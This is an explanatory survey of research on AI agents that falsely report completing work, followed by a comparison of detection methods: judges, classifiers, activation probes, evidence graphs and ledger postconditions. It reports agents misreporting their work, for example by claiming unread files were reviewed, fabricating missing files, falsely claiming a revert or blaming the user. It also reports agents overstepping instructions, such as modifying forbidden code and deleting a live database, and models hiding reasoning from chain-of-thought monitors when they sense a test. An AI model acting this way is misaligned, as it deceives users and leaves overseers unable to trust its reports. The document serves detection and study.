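| GLM-5.3-Flash | 60% | 67% | 58% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 67% | 85% | 63% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 57% | 82% | 74% |

The last two columns rank the models differently. Grok 4.6 rarely made a false statement about its coverage, but it did not mention the gap in two thirds of its incomplete reviews. Claude Opus 5 always either admitted the gap or denied it. Grok is preferable if the only goal is to avoid false statements, but Opus is better for readers who need to know what remains unread.

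In total, the runs made 409 false claims of a complete review, and 366 runs touched every file. Even if all 366 claimed a complete review, only 47% of such claims would be true. The test for touching a file is also very lenient, and 17.8% of the runs that touched every file read less than half the lines.

Smyth and colleagues are cautious about generalising these rates. They made the scenarios demanding because simpler collections of files didn't reliably produce the behaviour, and they developed the scenarios mainly by testing Claude Opus, which may have biased the results against that model. Twenty repetitions give a good estimate for one scenario, but five scenarios are a small sample of the work people give to agents. The eight proprietary models ran in their developers' own coding tools, so the table compares combinations of model and runtime. The 67.9% therefore shows what can happen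 on long, tedious reviews, and may not apply to an agent that handles one refund at a time, which has far fewer steps to skip.

### What the unread files contained

To test whether the gaps mattered, Smyth and colleagues planted one to four defects in each scenario, such as a fraud alarm whose response was switched off. They recorded in advance which lines a reader would need to see to identify each defect.

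| Type of run | Planted defects missed |
|---|---|
| Touched every file | 32% |
| Omission | 42% |
| Explicit overclaim | 58% |
| Admission | 77% |

Agents that falsely claimed a complete review missed defects 1.8 times as often as agents that touched every file. Most of the misses are explained by unread lines, not by the claim itself, because agents reported 83.2% of the defects whose evidence they had read and only 1.8% of the others. Agents that admitted a gap missed even more defects, but their readers knew the review was unfinished and could look further.

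### Requiring agents to delegate

Dividing the work among subagents is an obvious remedy for an incomplete review. Smyth and colleagues ran six models on the same scenarios, requiring the agent to use subagents in 600 runs and forbidding it to in another 600.

| | Subagents forbidden | Subagents required |
|---|---|---|
| Files touched, on average | 86.9% | 97.3% |
| Planted defects reported | 49.9% | 69.6% |
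| Incomplete runs | 342 | 195 |
| Misleading, among incomplete runs | 80.7% | 93.8% |

The paper concludes that subagents improve coverage but not honesty, which is correct for incomplete reviews. But a user who doesn't know whether a report is complete needs to know how often reports are misleading across all runs. The table implies about 276 misleading reports without subagents and 183 with them, a fall from 46% to about 31% of all runs. Subagents therefore reduced misleading reports mainly by leaving fewer gaps to report. Claude Sonnet 5 was an exception, with 45 misleading reports in 100 runs without subagents and 48 with them.

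Selection may partly explain the rise from 80.7% to 93.8%. Delegation completed many of the reviews, and those still incomplete may have had small gaps that the main agent didn't notice. An agent that delegates also depends on its subagents' completion claims, which it may pass on without checking.

### Progress reports during a task

Many runtimes also continue or stop a run based on the model's completion claims. Wang and colleagues examined 17 widely used agent frameworks, and in 13 of them the decision to stop depended on the model's output, such as a marker in its text or a reply without a tool call. OpenHands records a run as finished when the model replies in text without calling a tool, although it has a separate status for runs that are stuck.

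To test how accurate such signals are, Wang and colleagues instructed agents on τ²-bench's telecom tasks to end every message to the customer with one of four tags, indicating that the agent was gathering information, was ready to act, had changed something but not finished, or had completed the task. For each message, a program replayed the conversation up to that point and worked out the right tag from the state of the environment. If the agent had not yet changed anything, the program accepted either of the first two tags, since the environment looks the same in both cases.

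Four of the 12 models they tested usually left out the tag. The results for four generations of OpenAI models show how differently the others could fail:

| Correct tags | Before acting | Partway through | After completion |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 91% | 6% | 89% |
| GPT-5.5 | 99% | 12% | 87% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 96% | 42% | 68% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 100% | 100% | 48% |

The last two rows give results after Wang and colleagues removed a JSON wrapper from the models' replies. GPT-5.6 Sol often added this wrapper and GPT-6 Astra always did, and the program that read the tags rejected replies in this format. Without the correction, Astra scored zero at every stage, and a runtime with an equally strict parser would have received no progress reports from it.

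Most of the wrong tags partway through a task understated progress. In the five models that did worst at this point, 82% to 90% of the errors with a readable tag named a stage the agent had already left, and the other 10% to 18% claimed completion too early. Understating progress can cause harm too, because if the shop's agent has issued the refund but reports that it is only ready to act, a runtime that relies on the report may have the agent issue it again.

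Astra's errors after completion also all named an earlier stage. Gemini 3.8 Flash and Claude Opus 5 showed the same tendency and were correct about 64% of the time after completion. The program and the agents may be using different definitions of "completed". The program counts a task as complete once the environment is in the right state, but an agent may reasonably wait for the customer to say that the phone works. In ordinary tasks, Astra never used the "completed" tag at the 42 completed checkpoints where the customer had not yet given any such sign. Wang and colleagues note that they detected these signs by keyword and that the pattern doesn't prove caution is the cause.

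These results cast doubt on the assumption that agents claim every success. A tag isn't a closing message, so the 48% can't be used to calculate the airline likelihood ratio. But if only half of the successful airline runs ended with a claim, the ratio would fall from 2.2 to 1.1, and a claim would be almost no evidence of success.

Wang and colleagues also built StageIF, a set of 12 scripted office and support scenarios that let them choose exactly when a report was due. In these scenarios, agents left out the report or called another tool instead more often than they named the wrong stage. In one test, the researchers kept the task the same but took away a tool the agent still needed and told it that another system would handle the unfinished step. False reports of completion rose from 6.2% to 64.4%, averaged over nine models. The agents may have meant that their own part was done. If the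 shop moves refunds from its agent to the finance department, a "completed" status may likewise mean that the agent has passed on the request.

Missing reports can also do more harm than false ones. In a further test on whole tasks, Wang and colleagues compared a runtime that relied on progress markers with one that stopped when the model made no tool call. The marker version's completion rate was 13 percentage points lower. It stopped because of a missing marker in 22.7% of runs and because of a premature completion claim in 1.6%. In the other version, 45.5% of runs stalled when the agent wrote a message instead of acting.

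### Agents that cannot do the task

Guo, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Are Your Agents Upward Deceivers?*, took away the possibility of success. They gave 11 models 200 tasks with an obstacle, such as a broken file reader, and measured how often the agent disclosed it. They use "upward deception" for a case in which

Φ(R, g) > Φ(τ, g)

where g is the user's goal and R is the agent's final report. The symbol τ stands for the full record of what the agent did, and Φ is 1 for success and 0 for failure. The inequality holds when the task looks successful from the report but not from the record. Despite the name, the definition doesn't require an intention to deceive.

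| Obstacle | What the agent did without disclosing it | Average over 11 models |
|---|---|---|
| File reader is broken | Answered anyway | 63% |
| File doesn't contain the answer | Answered anyway | 76% |
| File is unreadable, but a similar one is nearby | Answered from the similar file | 54% |
| No download tool | Did not report the failed download | 72% |
| File to download doesn't exist | Did not report the failed download | 61% |

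In the last case, agents invented the missing file and saved it under the requested name in 45% of runs. An invented file counted only if neither the file nor the agent's reply contained any hint that it was synthetic. GPT-5 never hid that the file was missing, though it often wrote a substitute and labelled it as such. When the file reader was broken, however, GPT-5 answered without disclosing the problem in 62.5% of runs. GPT-5 also classified all the responses, including its own, which is a reason for caution in comparing it with the other models.

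The transcripts show that the agents often had the relevant information. In one, the agent's search of a medical file printed "Dose found: None", but the agent then picked a dose and gave a plausible explanation for it. Such cases are hard to attribute to a misleading tool. The percentages apply only to tasks designed to fail, mostly run on models from 2025, and can't be used to estimate how often agents make false claims in ordinary work.

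### Changes that made agents more honest

Guo and colleagues then changed the instructions for three of the models. The table gives the share of runs in which the agent did not disclose the problem, before and after each change.

| Change | DeepSeek-V3.1-Terminus | Kimi K2 | GLM-4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remove the required answer format | 88% → 48% | 95% → 73% | 88% → 53% |
| Remove the task that follows the download | 90% → 70% | 90% → 76% | 63% → 60% |
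| Remove hints about the file's content | 90% → 90% | 90% → 89% | 63% → 70% |
| Forbid guessing and ask for problems to be reported | 64% → 25% | 83% → 50% | 78% → 30% |

The answer format had a large effect. Many tasks told the agent to choose one of several options or to reply only with a data structure, which left no obvious place to say that it couldn't open the file. In a 2026 conference presentation of the same work, Guo and colleagues described giving the agent a dedicated tool for reporting failure. Undisclosed failures fell from 92.5% to 25.0% with the broken file reader, but only from 97.5% to 87.5% with the missing download tool.

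These are the best-tested explanations for false claims, because the researchers changed one feature at a time. So if a shop's refund agent must finish with a status, the permitted values should include "failed" and "unknown", and the instructions should explain when to use them. Even with an explicit instruction to report problems, the rate of false claims was still 25% to 50%, which suggests that the instructions are only part of the cause.

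### Why agents overclaim

Most explanations for the rest point to training. Developers improve models by reinforcement learning, in which a grader scores the model's attempts and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. Smyth and colleagues suggest two ways in which this could produce overclaiming:

- Graders may reward a convincing report because they can't tell whether the work behind it happened. A report that admits a gap might then score lower than one that hides it, and training would discourage honesty. Researchers call this specification gaming.
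- Training tasks may have been easy enough that models always did the work they reported. The score would then never have distinguished doing the work from claiming to have done it, and the difference would appear only on longer tasks. Researchers call this goal misgeneralisation.

These studies do not test either explanation directly, and Smyth and colleagues place such a test outside the scope of their paper. Some of the work they cite supports the first explanation. Other researchers found that training on human feedback can make a model better at convincing its evaluators without making it correct more often. OpenAI attributed its o3 model's false claims about its own actions to graders that rewarded attempts that looked successful. This is the developer's own diagnosis, but only OpenAI knows how it trained the model.

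OpenAI's remedy has had mixed results. According to Smyth and colleagues, OpenAI trained later models on impossible tasks and rewarded them for admitting failure. This may explain why GPT-5 always disclosed that a file didn't exist. But the GPT-5.6 models, which came after that change, were misleading in 93.6% of their incomplete reviews on OverclaimBench. Training on impossible tasks may not carry over to tasks that are possible but tedious. The comparison can't settle this, because nobody outside OpenAI can test the same models without that training.

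Evidence is also mixed on whether harder tasks lead to more false claims. They should if agents make false claims because claiming success takes less effort than doing the work. METR found that agents cheated most on its hardest tasks. In Advani's AppWorld data, however, agents claimed success in 88% of failures on the easiest tasks and 70% on the hardest. Those data come from older models and the percentages cover only failed runs, but a theory based on effort still has to account for them.

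Within both the Claude and the GPT families, Smyth and colleagues found no effect of model capability on how often an incomplete review was misleading. More capable models may still mislead less often overall if they leave fewer tasks unfinished.

An agent might also lose track of what it has done. Smyth and colleagues made sure that the files would fit in each proprietary model's context, but an agent can have a record of every file it opened and still fail to notice that 12 of 240 are missing. If this is the cause, the runtime could fix it by supplying a list of unopened files before the agent writes its report. This explanation doesn't fit all the data, however. An agent that has skipped 90% of its material should find the gap easier to notice, yet agents that had read less than a tenth of the material claimed a complete review about as often as those that had read nearly all of it.

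Smyth and colleagues found a related problem when they gave a model a single proof with a planted error and asked it to approve the proof. In some runs, the model approved it and restated the faulty step in its correct form without mentioning the change. It also claimed to have checked every line, though the faulty step was the only one without a justification. Smyth and colleagues interpret this as a sign that the model may have recognised a familiar argument and described the version it expected. That would explain how an agent can open a file, report that it is sound and miss an error it has just read.

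## Field data and developers' own audits of agents' reports

Researchers designed nearly all the tasks behind these measurements, and chose some because those tasks make false claims likely. Ordinary work has no known correct answers to check against, so researchers have looked for false claims there by searching developers' conversations with coding agents for complaints and collecting public bug reports about the tools. The companies that train the models also replay past work and have an automated monitor grade the result.

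### Complaints in 20,574 coding sessions

Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users*, analysed 20,574 sessions in which developers worked with coding agents on 1,639 projects. Most of the logs came from developers who published their chat histories between September 2024 and April 2026. The rest came from people who opted in to public logging in early 2026.

The study counts episodes, meaning breakdowns between developer and agent that the developer corrected or objected to in the conversation. GPT-5.4 read each session and extracted 29,896 candidate episodes, with quotations as evidence. In a second pass, the same model rejected almost half of them as unsupported, leaving 16,118. Two experts reviewed 200 of these and judged 93% to be genuine.

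GPT-5.4 then labelled each episode with one or more types of breakdown. It classed 22.58% as inaccurate self-reporting, in which the agent misstates the status of its own work, typically by claiming success too early. For example, an agent reports that a deployment succeeded, and the developer's next message shows that it didn't. On a sample of 100 episodes, the model's labels matched the experts' in 84% of cases.

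The 22.58% is a share of episodes and amounts to about 3,640 of them, or 17.7 for every 100 sessions. One session can contain several of these episodes, so at most 17.7% of sessions had a false report that the study detected. Nobody counted the true reports, so the fraction of completion claims that were false can't be calculated from the study.

The distinction also matters when comparing developers who used an agent inside a code editor with those who used one in a terminal, where developers tend to delegate larger tasks. The last row of the table is calculated from the published shares and session counts.

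| | Code editor | Terminal |
|---|---|---|
| Inaccurate self-reports, share of episodes | 20.36% | 26.66% |
| Episodes of any type per user message | 0.132 | 0.051 |
| Inaccurate self-reports per 100 sessions | about 17 | about 18 |

False reports made up a larger share of complaints in terminals than elsewhere, but they were about equally common per session. Their share was larger because terminal users complained much less about faulty code.

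Tang and colleagues also report that inaccurate self-reporting made up a growing share of episodes between February 2025 and April 2026. The number of episodes per user message fell over the same period, so false reports could have become less frequent per message even as their share of episodes grew. The share rose in both editor and terminal sessions, but the increase is statistically significant only when the two groups are combined. Terminal sessions have the higher share and mostly come from the later months, so part of the trend may reflect a change in who was being logged.

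Most episodes did little lasting harm. In 90.5% of them, the effect was extra work for the developer and lost trust, and only 11 of the 16,118 caused damage that was hard to reverse. Tang and colleagues warn against reading this as proof that the agents are safe, because developers were watching and could step in. Of the problems whose outcome was logged, the agent fixed 91% after the developer objected and 3% without an objection. This difference is largely a result of the method, because a problem that the agent corrects before the developer objects isn't counted as an episode.

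The logs contain little evidence of why agents misreport. The labelling model could not determine a cause for about half of the inaccurate self-reports, because the conversation includes the false statement but often not the project's actual state.

### Bug reports about coding agents

Al Hasan and Biswas (2026), in *What Breaks When LLMs Code?*, started from 16,586 issues, which are public bug reports on GitHub, for 13 models and coding tools. Three language models voted on which ones were relevant and cut the pile to 789. Three people then read those and confirmed 547 as operational safety failures, meaning unintended harm during ordinary, well-meant use. Three of the study's 33 categories concern what the agent told its user:

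| Category | What the agent did | Incidents |
|---|---|---|
| Deception | Claimed an action or investigation with no evidence of having performed it | 86 |
| Fabrication | Forged evidence, such as a fake terminal log | 53 |
| False assurance | Presented a flawed or unverified solution with great confidence | 50 |

Despite their names, the categories describe an agent's output, not its intent. "Deception" here is close to overclaiming, while false assurance is closer to false success. In one case of false assurance, an agent called its code production-ready when it contained 16 serious SQL injection vulnerabilities, which can let attackers run their own database commands.

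Al Hasan and Biswas add the three counts together and report 189 incidents. But one incident can carry several labels, so the number of distinct incidents is between 86 and 189, or 16% to 35% of the total. The paper's fabrication counts are also hard to reconcile. It lists 53 instances for the whole dataset, but a second set of labels, for the agent's actual behaviour, has 60 in bug-fixing tasks alone.

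The study rated 326 of the 547 incidents (60%) as high or critical in severity. Tang and colleagues' sessions look far milder, probably mostly because the two studies found their cases in different ways. A developer may complain in the chat about a small mistake, but is more likely to file a public report after losing a day's work. Al Hasan and Biswas acknowledge this bias. They also note that many of the incidents come from popular tools with busy issue trackers, such as Anthropic's Claude Code, which reflects how many people use and report on these tools more than how often they fail.

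The two studies establish that agents make false completion claims in ordinary work, without planted faults or impossible tasks, and that these claims account for a sizeable share of developers' complaints. Neither study gives a rate that a user could apply to estimate how likely an agent's next report is to be false.

### A revert that didn't happen

Al Hasan and Biswas cite a 2025 Fortune report on an agent from Replit, a coding platform, that ran unauthorized commands and deleted a live database during a code freeze. Their own main example is less dramatic but shows more clearly how a false report adds to the damage.

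In September 2025, a developer asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to patch a service running in production on Cloudflare Workers, a platform for hosting code. The developer wrote, "Do NOT modify any existing code, only ADD new code." The agent changed a configuration file anyway, and the system failed to start. When the developer pointed this out, the agent replied that it had reverted the file and that git diff, a command that lists the differences between two versions of a project, showed no changes. According to the developer, the changes were still there.

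The agent had separately added a software library without checking that it would work on Cloudflare. It declared the work complete and pushed the code, and the production system crashed. The developer had to make an emergency rollback and reported losing several hours to debugging.

This is the developer's account, and Al Hasan and Biswas quote no reply from Anthropic. It doesn't show whether the agent ran git diff and misread the output, ran it in the wrong place, or never ran it. Only the last would be overclaiming in the strict sense, and a trace of the session would show which happened. The developer had the same practical problem in each case, because the chat contained only the agent's claim about the output.

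In another incident, a user told an agent to keep the structure of a data-collection program. The agent rewrote it, the new code crashed, and the agent gave a false history of past changes to explain the crash. It later wrote, "I tried to blame the user instead of admitting I broke it." Al Hasan and Biswas quote several such confessions when discussing what causes these failures. The confessions are weak evidence of the causes, because a model that has just given a false account of its actions can also give a false account of its reasons, particularly when an angry user has already suggested one.

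### What Anthropic and OpenAI measure

AI developers publish a system card with each major model, describing how they tested it. According to Smyth and colleagues, Anthropic's cards for its Claude 5 models include a score for "false completion claims". In the card for Claude Opus 5, Anthropic also acknowledges that the model "can relay claims from subagents to users without verifying them".

The cards also score other kinds of honesty. Anthropic describes Claude Mythos 5.1 as "less honest under pressure" than other recent Claude models because it more often followed instructions to assert things it knew to be false. An agent that invents a refund has usually not been told to lie, so results on one kind of test may not carry over to the other.

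OpenAI counts "overclaiming success" among the misbehaviours it looks for in coding work. It uses deployment simulation, in which it takes real tasks that its employees gave to Codex, keeps the conversation up to a certain point, and has the new model produce the next turn. A language-model monitor then assigns a category of misbehaviour and a severity from 0 to 4. The results worsened before improving. OpenAI found that GPT-5.6 was more likely than GPT-5.5 to go beyond what users intended, and Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* adds that it sometimes lied to them.

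OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) compares Astra, the next flagship model, with GPT-5.6 Sol. The first two rows below come from replaying 54,218 employee tasks, and the next two from tests that OpenAI designed. The last row comes from Apollo Research, an outside organisation that tests models for deception and had three days with a near-final version of Astra.

| Measure | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
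|---|---|---|
| Tasks flagged at severity 1 or 2 | 19.46% | 13.62% |
| Tasks flagged at severity 3 or above | 0.135% | 0.063% |
| Misleading final report on a coding task | 4 times Astra's rate | – |
| No mention that the search tool was unavailable | 10 times Astra's rate | – |
| False data labels in a simulated research task | 36 of 100 runs | 17 of 10,000 runs |

The coding test is the most relevant here. It counts false reports of completed actions, verification, tool access and ongoing background work. OpenAI chose tasks likely to provoke such reports and omitted the standard instructions that discourage them in its products. The ratio is therefore evidence that Astra misleads less often than Sol under these conditions, but it is not an estimate of how often either misleads customers.

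OpenAI's summary of the replayed tasks highlights the second row, where Astra received about half as many flags. That row leaves out most overclaiming, because OpenAI gives overclaiming success as an example of a low-severity problem and reserves severity 3 for actions such as deleting cloud data without asking. The first row, which shows a 30% fall, is more relevant. It covers many kinds of minor misbehaviour, so the rate for overclaiming alone could have fallen by more or less than that, although OpenAI does list deception and concealed uncertainty among the categories that improved.

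The label "low severity" may also be wrong for a shop, since it would probably cover falsely telling a customer "your refund is on its way".

Part of the improvement may be an artefact of the monitor, which bases its verdict on the model's chain of thought, the reasoning that the model writes out before it acts. OpenAI found that Astra is less likely than Sol to put incriminating information there, so the monitor may miss false claims by Astra that it would have caught if made by Sol. The coding test should be less affected because it checks the final report.

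The realism of the replay is another limit. A language model supplied the tools' responses, using a reconstructed workspace where it could run code. A judge asked to pick the real run from a pair chose the replayed one 42.6% of the time, where 50% would mean it couldn't tell them apart. Astra's reasoning also showed awareness that it might be in a test in 9.6% of tasks, compared with 2.8% for Sol. After excluding tasks where either model showed this awareness, OpenAI still found 57% fewer severity 3 flags for Astra, so awareness that the models put into words doesn't seem to explain the difference.

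Apollo's comparison looks the most striking, at 36% against 0.17%, but Apollo itself puts little weight on it. At the highest reasoning setting, Astra showed awareness of being tested in about half of the samples, and Apollo concluded that low rates of misbehaviour under these conditions are not substantial evidence in either direction. Asking an agent to confirm its report is a natural first step for a worried user, but when testers asked Astra follow-up questions, it sometimes repeated its false claims or withheld a correction.

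### False claims that nobody noticed

Both field studies count only problems that somebody noticed and wrote about. In Tang and colleagues' data, developers noticed and objected to about 17.7 false claims per 100 sessions. The true number would be about 35 if developers objected to half of the false claims and about 89 if they objected to a fifth, but the logs don't show what share they objected to.

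The product can also fall because new models write more convincing reports, which lowers d and makes complaints rarer even if the agents make as many false claims as before. A fall in complaints is therefore good news only if users still check as carefully as they used to.

The missing cases are probably not a random sample either. A developer can check "the page now loads" by opening the page, but checking "I reviewed all 240 files" means going through the transcript, and agents on OverclaimBench often made that kind of claim falsely. Field data should therefore overrepresent claims that are quick to check, and will also miss failures like the longest ones in Wu's production record, which went unnoticed for weeks.

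The developers' audits avoid this problem because their monitors examine every task, whether or not anyone complained. But each developer picks its own tasks, definitions and monitor, and changes them from one card to the next. OpenAI went from six categories of misbehaviour to 11 between its last two flagship models. In the GPT-5.6 card, as Transformer pointed out, the longest bar in the misbehaviour chart represented about 0.25% of employees' coding tasks. In the Astra card, the monitor flagged something in nearly a fifth of such tasks for the same generation of models. It is reasonable to compare Sol with Astra within one card, since both models faced the same tasks and monitor, but not to compare figures across cards. Comparisons between OpenAI's figures and Anthropic's are even harder to make.

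The published scores don't show whether a Claude model or a GPT model will more often report refunds that were never made. To find out, a shop choosing between them would have to give both models the same refund requests and check their reports against Stripe's ledger.

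## Comparisons of methods for checking a completion claim

An agent's claim that it issued a refund is one of the easier ones to check, because Stripe keeps its own record of refunds. No such record shows whether an agent read a policy before answering or gave sound advice, and a shop with thousands of conversations can't pay someone to read them all. Researchers have built automatic checks that use the transcript, the wording of the reply, or the model's internal activations. These checks differ in how often they are wrong and how much harm their errors do.

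### Scoring a check

Most of these checks give each run a suspicion score, and researchers compare the checks by AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen false success gets a higher score than a randomly chosen true success, with a tie counting as half. A perfect check has an AUROC of 1, and guessing gives 0.5. A check with an AUROC below 0.5 tends to give true successes higher suspicion scores than false ones.

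The workload of the person reading the flagged runs depends on how common false successes are, which AUROC doesn't reflect. That person also needs the precision (the share of flagged runs that are false successes) and the recall (the share of false successes that get flagged).

### LLM judges

Advani tested five LLM judges, all released in 2024 or 2025, on the customer-service runs from τ²-bench. Each judge decided whether the agent had completed the task and gave its confidence. Some prompts left out the agent's closing message or all of its prose, while others added a checklist or an instruction to review the run turn by turn.

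| Judge | AUROC, whole conversation | AUROC, no closing message | Best of five prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.576 | 0.640 | 0.640 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.573 | 0.551 | 0.573 |
| o3-mini | 0.478 | 0.554 | 0.554 |
| GPT-4o | 0.488 | 0.521 | 0.545 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.530 | 0.534 | 0.538 |

Three of the judges also received the benchmark's task specification, including the expected actions. Even with this specification, Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored only 0.632. Missing information doesn't explain the result, because a careful reader could have compared the expected actions with the tool calls.

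Advani attributes the judges' errors to their treating confident language as evidence of completion. On a scale from 0 to 1, three judges rated runs containing phrases such as "successfully" as 0.27 to 0.36 less likely to have failed than runs in which the agent admitted failure, whatever the real outcome. True and false successes both tend to end with such phrases, so a judge that relies on them can't tell the two apart. Confident language is probably only part of the cause, because removing the closing message raised four judges' scores by at most 0.08 and lowered the fifth's.

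On AppWorld, where the judges saw only the agent's sequence of software requests, the best AUROC was 0.54. This is much weaker evidence against judges than it looks, because the test compared false successes with honest failures, and the agent had failed the task in both. A perfect judge would answer "not completed" every time and, if it were equally confident in each answer, would score 0.5.

### Text classifiers

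Advani also trained ordinary text classifiers on labelled runs. The simplest counts words and pairs of adjacent words, gives more weight to rare ones, and learns how strongly each predicts a false success. It reached an AUROC of 0.85 on τ²-bench tasks outside its training data. XGBoost, which combines many small decision trees, and a small neural language model both reached 0.83.

On AppWorld, XGBoost reached 0.95 from the sequence of requests alone. But the test runs for the four models total 1,879, exactly the combined number of false successes and honest failures in the data. So the classifier seems to have learned to predict whether a failed run ended with the status "success" or "fail", which the status field already records. The lower τ²-bench figure is more useful because it comes from comparing false successes with true ones.

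The classifiers' main weakness is that they learn surface patterns, which can change with the task or the model. The simplest classifier's AUROC was 0.90 on runs from a model absent from its training data. This may overstate how well it transfers, because the new model was doing the same tasks and the classifier may partly have recognised the hard ones. When Advani trained on airline runs and tested on retail runs, or the reverse, the average AUROC fell to 0.70. Training on runs by 2024 models from the original τ-Bench and testing on τ²-bench gave 0.73. This test is perhaps the closest match to a team that upgrades its model and keeps its old classifier.

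Training on labels from the new domain can recover some of the lost performance. When Advani added 100 false successes and 100 honest failures from that domain to the training data, the simplest classifier's score rose from 0.69 to 0.83, although XGBoost's got worse. The shop would need some other check, such as a ledger lookup, to produce those labels.

An agent's style can also mislead a classifier. Advani had GPT-4o rewrite the closing messages of 50 honest failures so that they claimed success, and the classifier changed its verdict to false success on ten. Those ten verdicts were correct, because a failed run that claims success is a false success, but Advani presents them as a sign of weakness. The classifier appears to have missed most of the other 40.

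A classifier can still help decide which runs a person should read. When Advani used the XGBoost classifier to flag the most suspicious tenth of the τ²-bench runs, it caught 72% of the false successes, and half of the runs it flagged were false successes. At those rates, if 1,000 conversations included 70 false successes, a reviewer would read 100 conversations and find about 50 of them.

The best judge caught 13% of false successes, and 58% of its flags were correct. This precision is higher than the classifier's but not directly comparable, because the published figures imply that nearly half of the runs in the judge's test set were false successes, compared with 7% in the classifier's. If 7% of the judge's runs were false successes, a rough recalculation suggests that it would catch about 15% of them and that only about one in nine of its flags would be correct. The classifier therefore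 performs better, though Advani describes it as suitable for choosing runs to review, not for acting alone.

### Monitors inside the model

A language model represents text as long lists of numbers, which it updates layer by layer. Xu, Song and colleagues (2026), in *MCAIR*, tested whether these numbers reveal that an agent is about to claim work it hasn't done. At every step of a run they recorded the list at the end of the model's input, taken from one of its middle or later layers. They then combined the lists:

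z = [h₁ ; weighted mean of hₜ₋ₖ … hₜ₋₁ ; hₜ]

Here h₁ comes from the first step, hₜ from the step that produces the final report, and the middle term from the two or three steps before that, with later steps counting more. A probe, here a simple statistical model, turns z into a risk between 0 and 1. The probe takes less than 0.2 milliseconds, while an LLM judge takes one to three seconds.

The test data were 3,210 runs by three small open models. The false claims came from the kinds of task that Guo and colleagues had designed to fail, such as those involving a file that doesn't exist. In the other runs, the models either honestly reported failure on those tasks or succeeded on a separate set of solvable ones.

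| Model | AUROC, probe | AUROC, best LLM judge | Precision, probe | Recall, probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 0.92 | 0.84 | 73% | 88% |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.91 | 0.83 | 78% | 83% |
| Gemma3-12B | 0.93 | 0.84 | 75% | 84% |

The judges did far better in this test than in Advani's τ²-bench test, though they were not stronger models. A broken file reader leaves an error in the transcript, and the judges could also see the files, whereas an airline agent that skips a required change may leave no error. A judge's accuracy therefore probably depends on whether the transcript contains evidence of the failure.

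The probe's scores may partly reflect how the dataset was built. Every false claim came from an impossible task, but 63% of the truthful runs came from solvable ones. A probe that could only tell impossible tasks from solvable ones, and otherwise guessed, would have an AUROC of 0.63 + 0.37 × 0.5, or about 0.82. To average 0.92, the probe must also distinguish false claims from honest failures on impossible tasks with an AUROC of roughly 0.79 or more, which is useful but less impressive than the headline figure.

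Like the text classifiers, the probe can fail on unfamiliar work. For Qwen3-8B, it scored 0.50 on web-research tasks when its training data included none. Adding a few labelled examples of each kind raised the score to 0.86. Xu and colleagues also note that each model needs its own probe, and that teams that rent a model from a provider usually can't see its internal numbers. A probe that compares a report with the agent's own run would probably miss a refund that the tool had falsely confirmed, because nothing in that run contradicts the claim.

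The same study also used the probe to trigger a correction. When the risk passed 0.5, the runtime prompted the agent to review what it had obtained and disclose any gap. This reduced false claims by Qwen3-8B from 81% of runs to 20%. An instruction to be honest, without the probe, reduced them to 33%, and combining the two reduced them to 10%. All of these tasks were impossible, so an agent that always admitted failure would have scored perfectly. The experiment therefore can't show how often the correction would make an agent deny a real success, although about a quarter of the probe's alarms in the detection test were false.

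### Linking claims to evidence

A more transparent method splits the agent's report into separate claims and links each one to a record that supports it, producing a claim-to-evidence graph. If the shop's agent writes, "I checked your order, refunded $40 and told the warehouse to expect the broken lamp," the report contains three claims, and each needs a supporting record.

| Claim | Record that would support it | Result |
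|---|---|---|
| Checked the order | A lookup of this order in the trace | Supported |
| Refunded $40 | A matching refund in Stripe's ledger | Depends on the ledger |
| Told the warehouse | A message to the warehouse in the trace | No such call |

The last row exposes overclaiming without any judgement about tone. The file coverage check in OverclaimBench applied the same principle to one kind of claim by searching the transcript for text from each file. The method can fail if it accepts unreliable records. For example, if the refund claim could link to the tool's reply, a false confirmation would support it. A person or, more often, another model also has to split the prose into claims, and may leave one out or attach a real record to the wrong claim.

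Some coding runtimes, such as OpenHands in the optional mode mentioned earlier, have a separate evaluator agent check completion claims. The evaluator's value depends mostly on its tools. If it only reads the transcript, it is an LLM judge, with the weaknesses that Advani measured. An evaluator that can check out the code and run the tests itself has new evidence, so its tendency to accept confident messages matters much less. As with any second check, the tests can't come from the agent under review.

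### A full postcondition for a refund

A state check examines the system the agent was supposed to change, without using the transcript or the model. For the broken lamp, the simplest state check is to look in Stripe's ledger for a refund of the order's payment. Mansoor and colleagues warn that checking only whether a record exists will pass an action that took partial effect.

Suppose the shop stores its own request number, 7731, with the refund. A fuller postcondition is:

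C(S') =
[exactly one refund in Stripe's ledger carries request number 7731]
∧ [it belongs to the payment for this order]
∧ [its amount is 4000 and its currency is US dollars]
∧ [its status is "succeeded"]
∧ [the refunds on this payment, leaving out failed ones, add up to the total the shop has approved for the order]

The expected amount must come from the order record and the shop's policy, not from the agent's request. The last clause catches a second $40 refund issued under a new request number but still allows a legitimate refund for the other lamp. The next table compares this postcondition with the existence check.

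| What the ledger shows | "A refund exists" | Full postcondition |
|---|---|---|
| One refund of $40, succeeded | Pass | True |
| One refund of $0.40, succeeded | Pass | False |
| One refund of $20, succeeded | Pass | False |
| Two refunds of $40, both succeeded | Pass | False |
| One refund of $40, pending | Pass | Unknown |
| One refund of $40, failed | Pass | False |
| No refund, two seconds after the request | Fail | Unknown |
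| No refund, after the longest possible delay | Fail | False |

A check that returns "unknown" should be repeated later. Mansoor and colleagues point out that an overly strict verifier can trigger needless retries, as would happen here if the shop treated "pending" as "false". They also suggest using a language model as the verifier when the state is unstructured, such as the text of an email. That may be the only option, but it reintroduces the errors of a model judge.

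Mansoor and colleagues' postcondition for the invoice task tests the invoice row but not the matching record that the agent must also create and mark as "RECORDED". Their postcondition for the customer task similarly leaves out the welcome message.

### A correct result reached the wrong way

Even a complete test of the final state does not check how the agent reached it. Advani describes work by Cao, Driouich and Thomas (2026), who examined τ-Bench runs that the benchmark had graded as successful and found procedural violations in 27% to 78% of them. Some agents skipped a required policy check or invented a communication, and others followed the wrong procedure but happened to reach the right state. Cao and colleagues used LLM judges for the parts of their method that depend on meaning, so their figures include some judging error.

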